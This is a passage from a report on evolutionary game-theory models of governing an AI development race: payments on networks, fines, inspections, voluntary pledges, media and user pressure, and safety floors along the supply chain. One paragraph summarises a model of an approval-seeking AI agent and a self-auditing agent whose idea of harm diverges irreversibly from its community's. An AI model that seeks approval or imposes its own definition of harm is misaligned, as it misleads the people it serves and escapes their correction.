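When players copied their best-earning neighbour, nearly all the harm occurred on networks with low clustering. Highly clustered networks could end up cooperating or not, depending on which strategies their hubs happened to start with, and a small intervention was often enough to move them towards cooperation. The cheapest approach on these networks was to wait until cooperators were seriously threatened and then pay all of them. In the 2019 study, Cimpeanu and colleagues found that paying while more than half the players still cooperated made the population rule more expensive with little or no benefit.

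When players chose at random which neighbour to imitate, small payments also did harm on highly clustered networks, although less readily. Whatever level of cooperation the body aimed for, the cheapest effective scheme still cost at most a tenth as much on these networks as on the others. Before the body paid anything, random imitation raised cooperation on the clustered networks and lowered it on the others. This may explain part of the gap, since the body had less additional cooperation to pay for on the clustered networks.

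For AI developers, this means the expected cost and risk of payments depend on which ties the outside body looks at. The investment ties on the earlier map of eight firms had no clustering, so a body that looked only at those would expect payments to be expensive and risky. Competition ties would connect nearly all the firms, so a body that looked at those would expect payments to be cheap and safe, although a network in which every firm competes with every other is not scale-free.

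Under random imitation, the population rule rarely did better than doing nothing unless it covered virtually every cooperator. That makes it simple to run but expensive.

The degree rule avoided the harm in the 2023 study, but it achieved little without very large payments. On networks with low clustering, the hubs mostly cooperated already, and the remaining defectors were near poorly connected players whom the payments did not reach. In the 2019 study, the degree rule could also reduce cooperation slightly when the threshold was about a tenth of the top player's ties. At that level the rule pays many more players, so it begins to resemble the indiscriminate payments that cause harm elsewhere.

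Under random imitation, neighbourhood payments were the cheapest way to reach the highest levels of cooperation on both kinds of network, but they also did the most damage when the payment or threshold was wrong. This is because they target cooperators in danger, who are also the ones next to defectors. Cimpeanu and colleagues reduced this risk by excluding the least connected players, using a cut-off of 0.05 on the degree scale. With best-neighbour copying, combining the neighbourhood and degree rules cost less than using either alone and never made things worse. The combination did little to raise cooperation on networks with low clustering. The 2019 study recommends it when the body doesn't know what kind of network it faces.

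### Why a grid is easier

Precise local payments were much safer when every player had the same number of connections. *Fostering Cooperation in Structured Populations Through Local and Global Interference Strategies* (Han, Lynch and colleagues, 2018) tested the population and neighbourhood rules on a square lattice of 10,000 players, with the same game and temptation of 1.8.

The required payment is easy to work out on a lattice. A lone defector surrounded by cooperators earns 4 × 1.8, or 7.2. If the body pays every cooperator, each of the defector's neighbours earns $3+\theta$, because three of its own neighbours cooperate. The cooperators behind them earn $4+\theta$. Players copy the highest earner they can see, so there are three possible results:

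| Payment | Result |
|---|---|
| below 3.2 | the defector's neighbours copy it |
| 3.2 to 4.2 | nobody changes, and the defector goes on exploiting four paid cooperators |
| above 4.2 | the defector copies its neighbours |

Under the population rule, cooperation rose and fell in cycles unless the threshold was close to 100%. Payments stopped once cooperation passed the threshold, then resumed after defectors recovered. The neighbourhood rule worked best when it paid cooperators with at most three cooperating neighbours, meaning those with at least one defecting neighbour. If the payment was at least 5.2, cooperation quickly reached 100% and the body could stop paying. This was considerably cheaper than paying every cooperator. Stricter rules, which paid only cooperators with at most one or two cooperating neighbours, kept cooperation stable but required payments in every generation.

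Han and colleagues also tried tailoring the payment to each player, which requires the outside body to know what individual players earn. In one version, if a cooperator's most successful neighbour defected, the body paid the cooperator just enough to earn more than that neighbour. In another, it paid enough to make defecting neighbours copy the cooperator as well. The second version cost less overall, because the body has to keep paying for longer if the neighbours continue to defect.

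A single payment can work everywhere on a lattice because no defector earns more than 7.2. On a scale-free network, however, a defecting hub with 50 cooperating neighbours earns 90. A payment sized for small players is therefore far too small near the hubs, and raising it to suit the hubs would waste money almost everywhere else. More information made payments more effective on the lattice, but on scale-free networks it mainly reduced the risk of doing harm.

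### A fairness game with the opposite result

The same line of research also includes a case in which unequal ties helped the outside body. Cimpeanu, Di Stefano and colleagues (2022) studied the Ultimatum Game in *Social Diversity Reduces the Complexity and Cost of Fostering Fairness*. One player proposes how to split a sum of money, and if the other rejects the split, neither gets anything. In simulated networks of 2,000 players, proposers offered either 10% or 60% of the sum, and the outside body tried to make the higher offer common.

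These figures show the lowest total cost at which each rule reached a given share of fair offers:

| Network | Fair offers wanted | Population rule | Neighbourhood rule | Degree rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low clustering | 75% | 168,655 | 112,870 | 66,891 |
| Low clustering | 90% | 176,377 | 112,870 | 143,260 |
| Low clustering | 99% | 293,956 | 112,870 | 512,727 |
| High clustering | 75% | 294,102 | 123,497 | 25,173 |
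| High clustering | 90% | 294,102 | 123,497 | 158,095 |
| High clustering | 99% | 342,927 | 123,497 | 1,260,950 |

The body could also be less strict about whom it paid on scale-free networks. The cheapest scheme there often paid anyone who rejected unfair offers, even if they made unfair offers themselves. On a lattice, the body nearly always did best by paying only players who both made fair offers and rejected unfair ones.

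The two games lead to opposite advice mainly because they differ in how players behave without payments. In the mild Prisoner's Dilemma, unequal ties already produce a lot of cooperation, so the outside body can add little and may disrupt what is there. In the other game, fair offers were rare without payments, partly because of the offer sizes the researchers chose, so almost any intervention helped. Once nearly all players were fair, unfair players also struggled to return, and the body could stop paying.

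The early race could resemble either game. Near the top of the dilemma region, unequal connections already make safe behavior common, and a careless payment could disrupt it. Near the bottom, most developers on a scale-free network remain unsafe, so payments could improve safety more, though the simulations don't show that the improvement would last.

The evidence that unequal networks also make fairness cheaper is weaker. *Promoting Fair Proposers, Fair Responders or Both?* (Cimpeanu, Perret and Han, 2021) reported that the neighbourhood rule reached 99% fair offers on a lattice at a total cost of only 1,395, even though the lattice had five times as many players as the scale-free network. But the two studies' totals are not comparable, because the lattice study set a fair offer at 50% and ran for 500 generations, while the scale-free study set it at 60% and ran for 500,000.

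The lattice study also shows how much the best threshold depends on the game. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the body did best by paying cooperators with up to three cooperating neighbours out of four. In the Ultimatum Game, it did best by paying fair players with at most one fair neighbour. Nobody has published the equivalent figure for the AI race, so an outside body could not simply take a threshold from either study.

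### Hubs first, small firms for the rest

The earlier simulations of the race favoured binding the best-connected firms, but Cimpeanu and colleagues conclude from the Prisoner's Dilemma that ignoring poorly connected players makes payments unprofitable or even futile. The fairness results suggest that both can be right, depending on how much compliance is sought. Paying hubs was the cheapest way to get 75% fair offers but by far the most expensive way to get 99%, because a hub's influence did not reach the last few players at the edges of the network and paying it more did little to help.

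The gains from binding hubs to safety in the early-race simulations levelled off in the same way. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the network structure had already produced most of the cooperation that hubs can bring about, and the remaining defectors were small players with few ties. A body could therefore start with hubs while most of the industry is unsafe, then turn to small firms near unsafe ones once further commitments from hubs stop having an effect.

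How far an outside body should try to raise compliance depends on how much harm an unsafe developer could cause. If each one causes limited harm, a body with little money could reasonably accept 75% compliance and spend nothing on firms at the edges of the network. If one careless developer could cause a catastrophe, the last firms to comply matter most, and the fairness table suggests that paying hubs would be a very poor way to reach them.

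### Judging a scheme by welfare

All of these comparisons ask how cheaply the body can reach a given level of cooperation. Nguyen, Huynh and colleagues (2025), in *Social welfare optimisation in well-mixed and structured populations*, instead measured total welfare, which they define as all players' payoffs minus the body's spending. Let $a$ be the amount that reaches a player for each unit the body spends. The players' payoffs include $a$ times the spending, so

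$$\text{welfare} = \text{earnings from the game} + (a-1) \times \text{spending}$$

If $a$ is 1, a payment just moves money from the body to the players, so it affects welfare only by changing behaviour. On a lattice with the neighbourhood rule set at three cooperating neighbours, the cheapest payment that kept cooperation above 90% was about 2.6. Welfare was highest at a payment of 3.0, which cost more. The larger payment probably converted players to cooperation sooner or more completely, and its extra cost did not lower welfare because the players received the money.

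If $a$ is below 1, for instance because administration uses up part of the budget, every unit spent also causes a loss. If $a$ is above 1, welfare in the well-mixed version of the model rises without limit as payments grow. This is a reason to distrust the measure when $a$ is above 1, because real bodies have limited money and raising it has costs.

In the early-race example with a disaster risk of 0.5, turning a hub and its nine partners from unsafe to safe raises their combined earnings by 229.5 per round. If half of each unit spent is lost before it reaches the firms, payments improve welfare as long as they total less than 459 per round. But at a disaster risk of 0.1, the same change lowers combined earnings by about 321 per round, so even a scheme that cost nothing and made all ten firms safe would reduce welfare, unless the measure of welfare also included harm to the public.

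*Evolutionary mechanisms that promote cooperation may not promote social welfare* (2024) likewise finds that cooperation can be high while welfare falls. *Co-evolution of social reward and punishment under institutional interventions* (2026) finds that two stable outcomes with similar levels of cooperation can differ substantially in welfare when the cost of maintaining them is included. Nguyen and colleagues did not test scale-free networks, where harmful payments are most likely, so it is unclear which of the three rules would yield the highest welfare among unequally connected firms.

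### Signs that payments are failing

A body that pays firms can watch for three kinds of trouble:

- Compliance repeatedly rises and falls. If it drops each time payments stop, the body is probably stopping too early, as on the lattice. If it drops while payments continue, the paid firms may be enriching unsafe rivals. The body can check this by comparing the earnings of unsafe firms that compete with paid firms with the earnings of other unsafe firms. If the first group is doing better and its neighbours are starting to copy it, the body should raise the payment or withdraw it, because continuing at the same level is likely to make things worse.

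- Spending does not fall as compliance spreads. Under a neighbourhood rule that works, fewer firms should qualify over time. A steady bill suggests that the payments protect complying firms without converting the unsafe ones beside them. A rising bill may mean that firms keep experimenting with shortcuts, which most of the Prisoner's Dilemma simulations exclude. In the lattice fairness study, Cimpeanu and colleagues raised the rate of random experimentation from one decision in 10,000 to one in 100. The cheapest way to reach 99% fairness with the population rule then rose from 999 to 487,514, because the body had to pay all the time. With the neighbourhood rule it rose only from 1,395 to 5,957.

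- Firms stop complying when the payments stop. The body can test for this early by ending payments to a few firms and watching them and their neighbours. In an early race with a disaster risk below about two-thirds, a relapse is likely wherever firms have similar numbers of ties. At a risk of 0.7, a relapse in a well-mixed industry with less than about 79% compliance may only mean that the body stopped before safety could sustain itself, but a relapse well above that level suggests that the body has overestimated the disaster risk or underestimated how much time firms save by skipping precautions.

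## Fines, inspections and voluntary agreements

Instead of paying developers that take precautions, an outside body can fine those that don't. A developer pays only if the body catches it, so what matters is the expected penalty: the probability of detection multiplied by the fine. If the body catches an unsafe developer with probability $q$ in each round and fines it $F$, safety becomes risk-dominant in a well-mixed population when

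$$\Pi_{SS}+\Pi_{SU} > \Pi_{US}+\Pi_{UU}-2qF$$

The penalty appears twice because an unsafe developer faces it whether its rival is safe or unsafe.

### How large the fine has to be

In the early-race example, with a disaster risk of one half, the safe payoffs add up to 52.8 and the unsafe ones to 113.85. The expected penalty must be at least half the difference, or about 30.5 per round. If the body catches an unsafe developer in one round out of four, each fine must be at least about 122. The fine is much larger than the cost of precautions, which is 1 per round, because a developer that skips them also gains a much better chance of the prize.

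The body might want the fine to do slightly more or less than this:

| Purpose of the fine | Expected penalty per round | Fine at 25% detection |
|---|---|---|
| Keep a developer safe when its rivals are safe | 24.6 | 98 |
| Make safety risk-dominant | 30.5 | 122 |
| Make safety pay even when rivals are unsafe | 36.45 | 146 |

A body could therefore start with a high penalty and reduce it by about a third once nearly every developer is safe.

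The right penalty also depends on the body's estimates of disaster risk and of how much speed developers gain by skipping precautions. At a disaster risk of 0.7, an expected penalty of about 8 makes safety risk-dominant. At a risk of 0.5, the expected penalty needed rises to 49 if skipping precautions doubles a developer's speed. At a risk of 0.1, developers facing a penalty of 30.5 would keep skipping precautions and pay it like a tax out of earnings of 68.9.

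These figures assume that a developer pays its fines even after a disaster. If a disaster leaves a developer with nothing, only those that avoid disaster pay, and the expected penalty has to double to about 61.

A body could instead take everything from a developer it catches, including the prize. This has the same effect as raising the disaster risk, because an unsafe developer keeps its gains only if it escapes both disaster and detection. In the example, the chance of detection over the whole race must be at least 54%. An unsafe developer needs about 67 rounds to finish, so a detection chance of just over 1% per round is enough.

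Publicity is far weaker because it doesn't affect the prize. Even if customers learn of every violation, the safe payoffs add up to 54 and the unsafe ones to 112.5, so the body still needs an expected penalty of about 29. Han and colleagues also tried a harsher version in which an exposed developer loses its market income in every later round. This didn't change the early-race results, but in the late race it had the same effect as detecting every violation.

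Much smaller penalties are enough in a late race. When the disaster risk is 0.55 and there is no chance of exposure, developers are too reckless, but an expected penalty of about 0.2 per round makes safety spread. An exposure probability of 0.3 would have the same effect without any fine.

### Slowing unsafe developers down

A penalty can also reduce a developer's speed, which matters more than income in an early race. *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* studies this in a well-mixed population of 100 developers, where the developers themselves impose the sanctions. A sanctioning developer slows a rival that has been unsafe from the next round on, for example by reporting it to the authorities or refusing to collaborate, but this also slows the sanctioning developer.

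Suppose each of the two loses the same amount of speed, $x$. The unsafe developer then needs $r$ rounds to finish, and sanctioning is risk-dominant over unsafe behaviour when

$$p_r > 1-\frac{1}{s+2W/r}, \qquad r=\frac{W-x}{s-x}$$

With an unsafe speed of 1.5 and a race of 100 rounds, this gives:

| Speed that both lose | Sanctioning wins above a disaster risk of |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.78 |
| 0.5 | 0.72 |
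| 1 | 0.60 |
| 1.5 | 0.33 |

With a loss of 1.5, neither developer ever finishes, and sanctions work throughout the dilemma region, even though they hurt both developers equally. This is because the safe developer was losing anyway, while the unsafe developer's average earnings fall with every extra round.

This result depends on averaging payoffs per round. With a loss of 1, for instance, the unsafe developer still wins the whole prize, but later. If developers care about total winnings and can wait, such a sanction won't deter them. Deterring them requires a sanction that stops the unsafe developer or lets the safe one overtake it.

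Sanctions strong enough to let a safe developer overtake an unsafe one also risk over-regulation. Suppose a sanction slows the unsafe developer by 0.7 and the sanctioning developer by only 0.1. Their speeds become 0.8 and 0.9, so the safe developer wins the race. Sanctioning then spreads even at a disaster risk of 0.1, which is over-regulation in the model's sense because developers would earn more if all of them skipped precautions.

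Sanctions are also vulnerable to free-riding. When everyone is safe, safe developers that don't sanction others do as well as those that do, so they can gradually replace the sanctioning developers. Unsafe developers then return because nobody punishes them, and the cycle begins again.

Rewards work in the other direction: a safe developer speeds up another safe developer, for instance by sharing staff or knowledge. If the reward adds $g$ to the recipient's speed and takes $h$ from the giver's, rewarding is risk-dominant over unsafe behaviour when

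$$p_r > 1-\frac{1+g-h}{3s}$$

This improves on ordinary safe behaviour only if $g$ is larger than $h$. For example, a reward that adds 3 to the recipient's payoff and takes 1.5 from the giver's lowers the threshold from 0.78 to 0.44. Rewarding developers remain rare because they always lose out to safe developers that accept help but give none. They still help safety recover, because they can displace unsafe developers before ordinary safe developers displace them.

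In the dilemma region, sanctions reduced unsafe behaviour at least as much as rewards did, except where rewards were costly but had an effect much larger than their cost. At low disaster risks, rewards did no harm because ordinary safe developers replaced the rewarding ones, and unsafe developers then replaced the ordinary safe ones. These results therefore favour rewards when the risk is unknown and strong sanctions when it is known to be high, as with new aircraft or medical products.

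An outside body could remove the free-riding problem by imposing the delay itself, for example by holding up a product's approval, so that no safe developer has to slow down. But if the body slowed every unsafe developer to below the speed of a safe one, safety would spread at any disaster risk, including risks at which speed is preferable in the model.

### What rewards and punishments cost the body

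Punishing violators costs a body little when there are few of them, while rewarding everyone else costs a lot. Duong and Han (2021), in *Cost efficiency of institutional incentives in finite populations*, worked out when this makes punishment the cheaper choice. They used a well-mixed population playing the Donation Game, in which a cooperator pays a cost to give the other player a larger benefit. The body spends $\theta$ to raise one cooperator's payoff by $\theta$, or to lower one defector's payoff by the same amount. If $i$ of $N$ players cooperate, a round of rewards costs $i\theta$ and a round of punishments costs $(N-i)\theta$. The expected totals are

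$$E_{\text{reward}}=\frac{\theta}{2}\sum_{i=1}^{N-1}(n_{1,i}+n_{N-1,i})\,i$$

$$E_{\text{punish}}=\frac{\theta}{2}\sum_{i=1}^{N-1}(n_{1,i}+n_{N-1,i})(N-i)$$

Here $n_{1,i}$ is the expected number of times the population has $i$ cooperators if it starts with one cooperator, and $n_{N-1,i}$ is the expected number if it starts with one defector.

Let $d$ be the amount by which a defector out-earns a cooperator. Duong and Han proved that rewards cost less when $\theta$ is below $d$, and punishments cost less when it is above. A weak incentive leaves most players defecting, so there are few cooperators to reward. A strong one leaves few defectors to punish. To keep the population cooperating for a share $\omega$ of the time, the body needs

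$$\theta \ge d+\frac{1}{(N-1)\beta}\ln\frac{\omega}{1-\omega}$$

For any target above one half, the last term is positive and $\theta$ exceeds $d$. Punishment is therefore cheaper for a body that wants cooperation most of the time, provided that a unit of spending has the same effect on payoffs either way.

With 100 players who nearly always copy the better earner, rewards cost only about 19% more than punishments. But the formulas count only the periods when the group includes both cooperators and defectors. If everyone complied and the body kept its scheme going, rewards would cost $N\theta$ in every round and punishments would cost nothing. On the other hand, both formulas assume that the body knows who is defecting, whereas a real body has to keep paying for inspections even when they find no violations.

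*Cost of institutional incentives for promoting cooperation in 2×2 games* (Duong, Durbac and Han, 2025) extends the analysis to games where the advantage of defecting changes with the number of cooperators, as it does in the race. The average advantage then replaces $d$. For 100 developers in the early-race example, it is about 31, close to the 30.5 calculated above for a large population. If developers copy with $\beta$ at 1, an expected penalty of 31 keeps the industry safe 99% of the time. If $\beta$ is 0.01, developers respond less sharply to earnings, and the penalty has to be about 36 for the same result. At 25% detection, this raises the fine from 124 to 142.

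The 2025 study also considers a mixed scheme that uses whichever incentive costs less at the time:

$$\text{cost}=\min\left(\frac{j}{a},\frac{N-j}{\hat a}\right)\theta$$

The number of cooperators is $j$, while $a$ and $\hat a$ measure how much a unit spent on rewards or punishments changes a player's payoff. If both equal 1, the costs for 100 developers, in multiples of $\theta$, are:

| Developers complying | Rewards only | Punishments only | Mixed |
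|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 90 | 10 |
| 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| 90 | 90 | 10 | 10 |

The outside body rewards early adopters until half the industry complies, then switches to punishing developers that still don't comply. If rewards are twice as effective as punishments per unit spent, it switches when two-thirds of the industry complies.

The scheme that costs the body least may be a poor one for total welfare. Nguyen, Huynh and colleagues (2026), in *Social welfare optimisation under institutional reward and punishment*, apply the earlier measure of welfare, players' payoffs minus the body's spending, to punishments as well as rewards. If 90 developers comply, ten do not, and both kinds of incentive are fully effective, rewarding each complier with 1 costs the body 90 but leaves welfare unchanged. Punishing the ten violators costs the body only 10, but welfare falls by 20 because the violators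 also lose 10. The violators' loss is a real loss of welfare if the punishment blocks a useful product. If the punishment is a cash fine, the body receives the money and could spend it on something else, so the real harm is smaller than the model's figure.

### Paying developers that sanction others

An outside body could also solve the free-riding problem by paying those who enforce the rules. *Co-evolution of social reward and punishment under institutional interventions* combines incentives from an institution with incentives that players give each other. The players in its Prisoner's Dilemma are ordinary cooperators, defectors, cooperators that punish defectors, and cooperators that reward other cooperators.

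In this model, paying players who punished or rewarded others substantially raised both cooperation and welfare, while paying ordinary cooperators had little effect. Punishment by players raised cooperation the most, but rewards between players raised welfare more. When the institution did the punishing, only penalties on defectors worked consistently. Penalties on players who punished or rewarded others reduced cooperation.

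In the well-mixed version, if punishing a defector costs $\epsilon$ and a share $y$ of players defect, punishing players earn $\epsilon y$ less than ordinary cooperators. The body can close that gap with a payment that shrinks as defectors disappear. Players that reward others earn $\epsilon(1-y)$ less than ordinary cooperators, so the payment they need grows as cooperation spreads.

For AI developers, this would mean paying a laboratory that reports a rival's violation. In the model, punishing players always recognise defectors and never attack anyone else. A real competitor would profit from a false accusation, so the body would have to verify each report before paying.

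### Inspectors with incentives of their own

Fines depend on detecting unsafe behaviour, and the regulators who check for it may cut corners too. *Both eyes open* (2023) considers a market in which a government pays private regulators to check AI companies. It compares a "bounty", which pays regulators only when they catch unsafe behaviour, with a "vigilant" incentive, which pays them unless they miss unsafe behaviour.

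A simple example shows how each affects an inspector's effort. Suppose a careful inspection costs the inspector 2 and finds 80% of violations, while a cursory one costs nothing and finds 20%. The payment is 10. The inspector's average profit per inspection is:

| Share of developers unsafe | Bounty, careful | Bounty, cursory | Vigilant, careful | Vigilant, cursory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 1 | 7 | 6 |
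| 10% | −1.2 | 0.2 | 7.8 | 9.2 |
| 0 | −2 | 0 | 8 | 10 |

Under a bounty, inspectors earn almost nothing once developers behave well, so they have reason to quit, and violations can then return. This fits the finding in *Both eyes open* that bounties destabilise the market for regulators, whereas vigilant incentives can sustain it. Bounties also give inspectors a reason to want violations to continue.

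In the example, though, vigilant pay alone doesn't ensure careful work. Under either scheme, inspectors gain from being careful only if more than a third of developers are unsafe, because when violations are rare, a careless inspector has few to miss. The body could fix this by planting violations, such as an AI system with a known fault, and withholding payment from inspectors who miss them. With a payment of 40, one planted case in every 12 inspections would be just about enough, even if all real developers were safe.

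The less thorough the inspections, the larger the fine must be. In the early-race example, the fine would need to be about 38 with careful inspectors, who have an 80% chance of detection, and 153 with cursory ones, who have a 20% chance.

Strict regulators can also suppress useful development, so *Both eyes open* advises against making the payments too generous, except where AI could do great harm to outsiders. The government must also keep assessing how well the market works, even when it hires private inspectors.

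### Voluntary agreements with penalties for breaking them

A universal fine requires the body to judge whether the race is dangerous enough to need one. Han proposes voluntary agreements that penalise only broken pledges, so the developers make part of that judgement themselves.

Whether developers join a voluntary agreement depends on what a pledge requires when a rival refuses to make one. At a disaster risk of one half, two developers that keep a pledge earn 51 each. Without an agreement, both would skip precautions and earn 38.25 each. If a pledge binds a developer only towards rivals that have also pledged, a developer that offers to pledge gains 12.75 if its rival accepts and loses nothing if the rival refuses. Joining is therefore worthwhile as long as the agreement costs less than 12.75 per round to run.

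At a disaster risk of 0.1, the same pledge would reduce each developer's earnings from 68.9 to 51, so they would not join the agreement. A universal fine large enough to enforce safety would impose that loss on them. The agreement avoids the loss even if the body does not know the risk, provided that the developers do.

Some developers will pledge in order to exploit those that intend to keep their pledge. A developer that secretly skips precautions against an honest partner earns 75.6 instead of 51, so the expected sanction must exceed 24.6 per round to deter this. If cheating is detected 25% of the time, the fine must be above about 98. If half of those who pledged were already cheating, the expected sanction would have to be 30.5 for honest developers to do as well as the cheaters, the same as under a universal fine.

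If the sanction is too small, the agreement could go through a cycle. Cheats would earn more than honest members and replace them. Once most members were cheats, they would face sanctions and have few honest partners to exploit, so they would do better outside the agreement. Developers outside would then gain by forming an honest agreement again.

The condition about rivals is essential because few developers would sign a pledge that bound them whatever their rivals did. A signatory would earn 1.8 against an unsafe rival that had not joined. But a real company can't easily use one safety process against some competitors and a different one against others. It would need a rule such as keeping the pledge only while all its main rivals keep theirs, which would let one rival's refusal undo the agreement.

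Voluntary agreements also protect the public poorly when much of the harm falls on outsiders. Developers gain from joining only when the risk of disaster is above 0.33, but society needs precautions once it reaches 0.17 if outsiders lose as much as the developer. Between those values, no developer would join an agreement that the public needs, and the outside body would have to rely on compulsory rules.

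### Pressure from the media and users

Even if formal penalties are weak, developers may still fear losing customers. *Can Media Act as a Soft Regulator of Safe AI Development?* (Correia da Fonseca, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) models users who can adopt every AI product, adopt none or follow one of two media outlets. One outlet investigates developers and charges for its advice. The other is free but right only half the time. Developers choose between making safe products, which cost more, and unsafe ones.

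Media coverage could produce widespread adoption of safe products, but not if the reports were too unreliable, the information cost users too much or safety cost developers too much. The payoffs explain why. Let $m$ be the accuracy of the investigating outlet, $x$ the share of users who follow it, $b_c$ a developer's income from each adoption and $c_c$ the extra cost of a safe product. Safety pays when

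$$x(2m-1)b_c > c_c$$

If safety costs 40% of the income from an adoption and the outlet is right 90% of the time, at least half of all users must follow it. If the outlet is right 70% of the time, every user must follow it. Users who don't follow the outlet put no pressure on developers, because their decisions don't depend on whether the product is safe.

As more developers become safe, users also have less reason to check, which weakens the pressure on developers. Suppose users gain 1 from a safe product, lose 2 from an unsafe one and pay 0.1 for reports that are right 90% of the time. Once about 89% of developers are safe, users do better to adopt everything without reading the reports. If the reports cost 0.5, users stop reading them at 68%. Developers can then cut corners again.

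After a Vox investigation revealed contract terms that stopped departing staff from criticising OpenAI, the company removed the terms. This shows that publicity can change a developer's conduct, though dropping a contract term is a much smaller concession than slowing development. The media model also includes no prize for finishing first, so media pressure is more promising in late races.

Users can also check products themselves. In *Trust or Check?*, Bashir, Song and colleagues (2026) define trust as checking less often and model repeated interactions between users and developers. Three outcomes can last: users refuse unsafe products, widely adopt unsafe products, or widely adopt safe ones. The safe outcome requires that the penalty for unsafe behaviour exceed the extra cost of safety, and that checks be cheap enough for users to keep making them at least occasionally.

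A developer whose users always adopt its product earns $b_c-c$ per round if it is safe and $b_c-v$ if it is unsafe, where $b_c$ is its income, $c$ is the cost of safety and $v$ is the penalty. Safety is therefore more profitable only if the penalty exceeds the cost of safety. Users who check every round abandon an unsafe developer after the first, so it averages $(b_c-v)/r$ over $r$ rounds. With an income of 4, a safety cost of 1 and ten rounds, an unsafe developer would average 0.4 per round even without a penalty, against 3 for a safe one.

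Constant checking is expensive, but users can check less often once a developer has a safe record. In one strategy in the model, a user checks every round until the developer has been safe for a set number of rounds, then checks only occasionally. Over 50 rounds, a user who checks the first five and a tenth of the rest makes about 19% as many checks as one who checks every round. Users are less likely to check even this often if checks are expensive, and they may adopt products without checking if even an unsafe one would be somewhat useful.

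In the user-trust model, the penalty only has to exceed the cost of safety, which is 1 per round in the race. In the early race, the expected penalty must be about 30 times as large because there is a prize for speed. The user-trust model leaves out that prize, so its condition is a minimum, not a recommended fine.

Checks also have to measure the right thing. *The Two Genie Game* (Lewis-Sandy, 2026) models a community choosing between an AI agent that seeks approval and one that audits its own actions for harm. The whole community could come to choose the self-auditing agent and still end up worse off if the audit defined harm differently than the community did. The model included no way to reverse the choice after that point.

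### Fines where some developers are hubs

Almost none of this work includes hubs. The studies of sanctions, incentive costs, media and user trust use well-mixed populations, and the study of paying players that sanction others uses only a well-mixed population and a square lattice. Cimpeanu and colleagues varied the exposure probability on networks with hubs, but their race model has no fines. Nobody appears to have tested whether any of these penalties works better or worse when some developers have more ties than others.

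Under the early-race payoffs, a hub with nine safe partners earns 459 per round if it is safe and 680.4 if it is not. An expected penalty of 24.6 would deter a firm with one safe partner, but deterring the hub would take about 221. A fixed fine set to deter the first firm would therefore be far too small for the hub, whereas a fine that grew with a firm's sales or number of markets could deter both.

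Even the larger penalty might not stop others from copying the hub. After a penalty of 221, the hub would still earn 459, while each safe partner earned 1.8. If partners copy whoever earns most, the expected penalty would have to approach 679 to stop them from copying the hub.

A fixed fine could even help an unsafe hub. Suppose its nine partners are also unsafe, and every unsafe firm faces an expected penalty of 40. If the partners choose their best response to the hub, they switch to being safe, because each would earn 1.8 by complying but lose 1.75 after the penalty by staying unsafe. Their compliance raises the hub's income before the penalty from 344.25 to 680.4, a gain of about 336, which far exceeds the hub's own penalty of 40.

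Hubs could similarly undermine a voluntary agreement. If each firm keeps its pledge only while all its rivals do, one hub's refusal to join releases every firm tied to it from its pledge. A body negotiating such an agreement would need to get the hubs to join before asking smaller firms to commit.

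## Placing safety requirements along the supply chain

Commitments, payments and fines all act on developers as competitors that copy one another. The race model leaves out the tie between a firm that builds a general-purpose AI model and the firms that adapt it. For example, a health company might fine-tune a laboratory's language model to answer patients' questions. Many adapters can depend on one supplier, as the links between fine-tuned models showed. Safety work on the general model reaches all of them through the model itself, whether or not they copy the supplier's conduct. The outside body has to decide whether to set requirements for the supplier, the adapters or both, and a rule for one can change how much safety work the other does.

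### A game between a supplier and an adapter

Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, model this choice as a game with the following order of moves:

1. The regulator announces a minimum safety level, or floor, for the supplier, the adapter or both.
2. The two firms agree how to share the revenue.
3. The supplier builds the model to a safety level $z_0$, or withdraws.
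4. The adapter raises safety to a final level $z_1$, or withdraws.
5. The firms sell the product and share the revenue. If either has withdrawn, both earn nothing.

In the simplest version, customers pay $r$ for each unit of final safety. The supplier receives a share $\delta$ of the revenue and the adapter receives the rest. Their profits are

$$U_{\text{supplier}} = \delta r z_1 - c_0 z_0^2$$

$$U_{\text{adapter}} = (1-\delta) r z_1 - c_1 (z_1 - z_0)^2$$

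The numbers $c_0$ and $c_1$ set how expensive safety work is for each firm. Because costs grow with the square of a firm's contribution, each further unit costs more than the last.

Without a safety floor, the adapter adds safety until another unit would cost more than the adapter's share of the revenue from that unit. It therefore adds $(1-\delta)r/2c_1$, regardless of how much the supplier has done. By the same reasoning, the supplier provides $\delta r/2c_0$.

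### How a weak floor can lower safety

Suppose revenue is 2 per unit of final safety, the supplier and adapter split it equally, and both cost coefficients are 1. The supplier then provides 0.5 units of safety and the adapter adds 0.5, so final safety is 1.0. Each firm makes a profit of 0.75.

Now suppose the outside body sets a floor of 0.9 for the adapter alone. Final safety falls from 1.0 to 0.9, even though the product already exceeded the floor. The supplier knows that the adapter must reach 0.9 even if it starts from nothing, so the supplier provides no safety and earns 0.9 at no cost, which is more than 0.75. The adapter does all the safety work and keeps 0.09, which is still better than withdrawing.

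Without the floor, this would not have paid. The adapter would have added only its usual 0.5, and the supplier would have earned 0.5.

Different combinations of floors give these results:

| Floor on supplier | Floor on adapter | Supplier provides | Final safety | Supplier's profit | Adapter's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | none | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| none | 0.9 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.09 |
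| 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 1.0 | none | 1.0 | 1.5 | 0.50 | 1.25 |
| none | 2.0 | 0.59 | 2.0 | 1.66 | 0 |
| 1.0 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Adding a floor of 0.5 for the supplier restores the original outcome. A floor of 0.39 would be enough, because a supplier that provided only 0.39 would earn slightly less than 0.75, so it would go back to providing 0.5.

In this example, any floor between 0.75 and 1.0 on the adapter alone lowers safety. With a floor below 0.75, the supplier gains nothing by cutting its contribution. A floor just above 0.75 does the most harm, removing almost a quarter of the product's safety. The supplier cuts its contribution because the rule guarantees that someone else will do its work. This differs from the harm done by small payments, which kept cooperators in place for defectors to exploit.

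### When the harm occurs

Laufer and colleagues prove that every game of this form has some harmful floor if both firms receive part of the revenue. A floor on the adapter lowers safety when it is below the level the firms would reach without a floor and the supplier earns more by leaving compliance to the adapter than by carrying on as before. A floor at or above that level can't lower safety, but it may drive firms out of the market.

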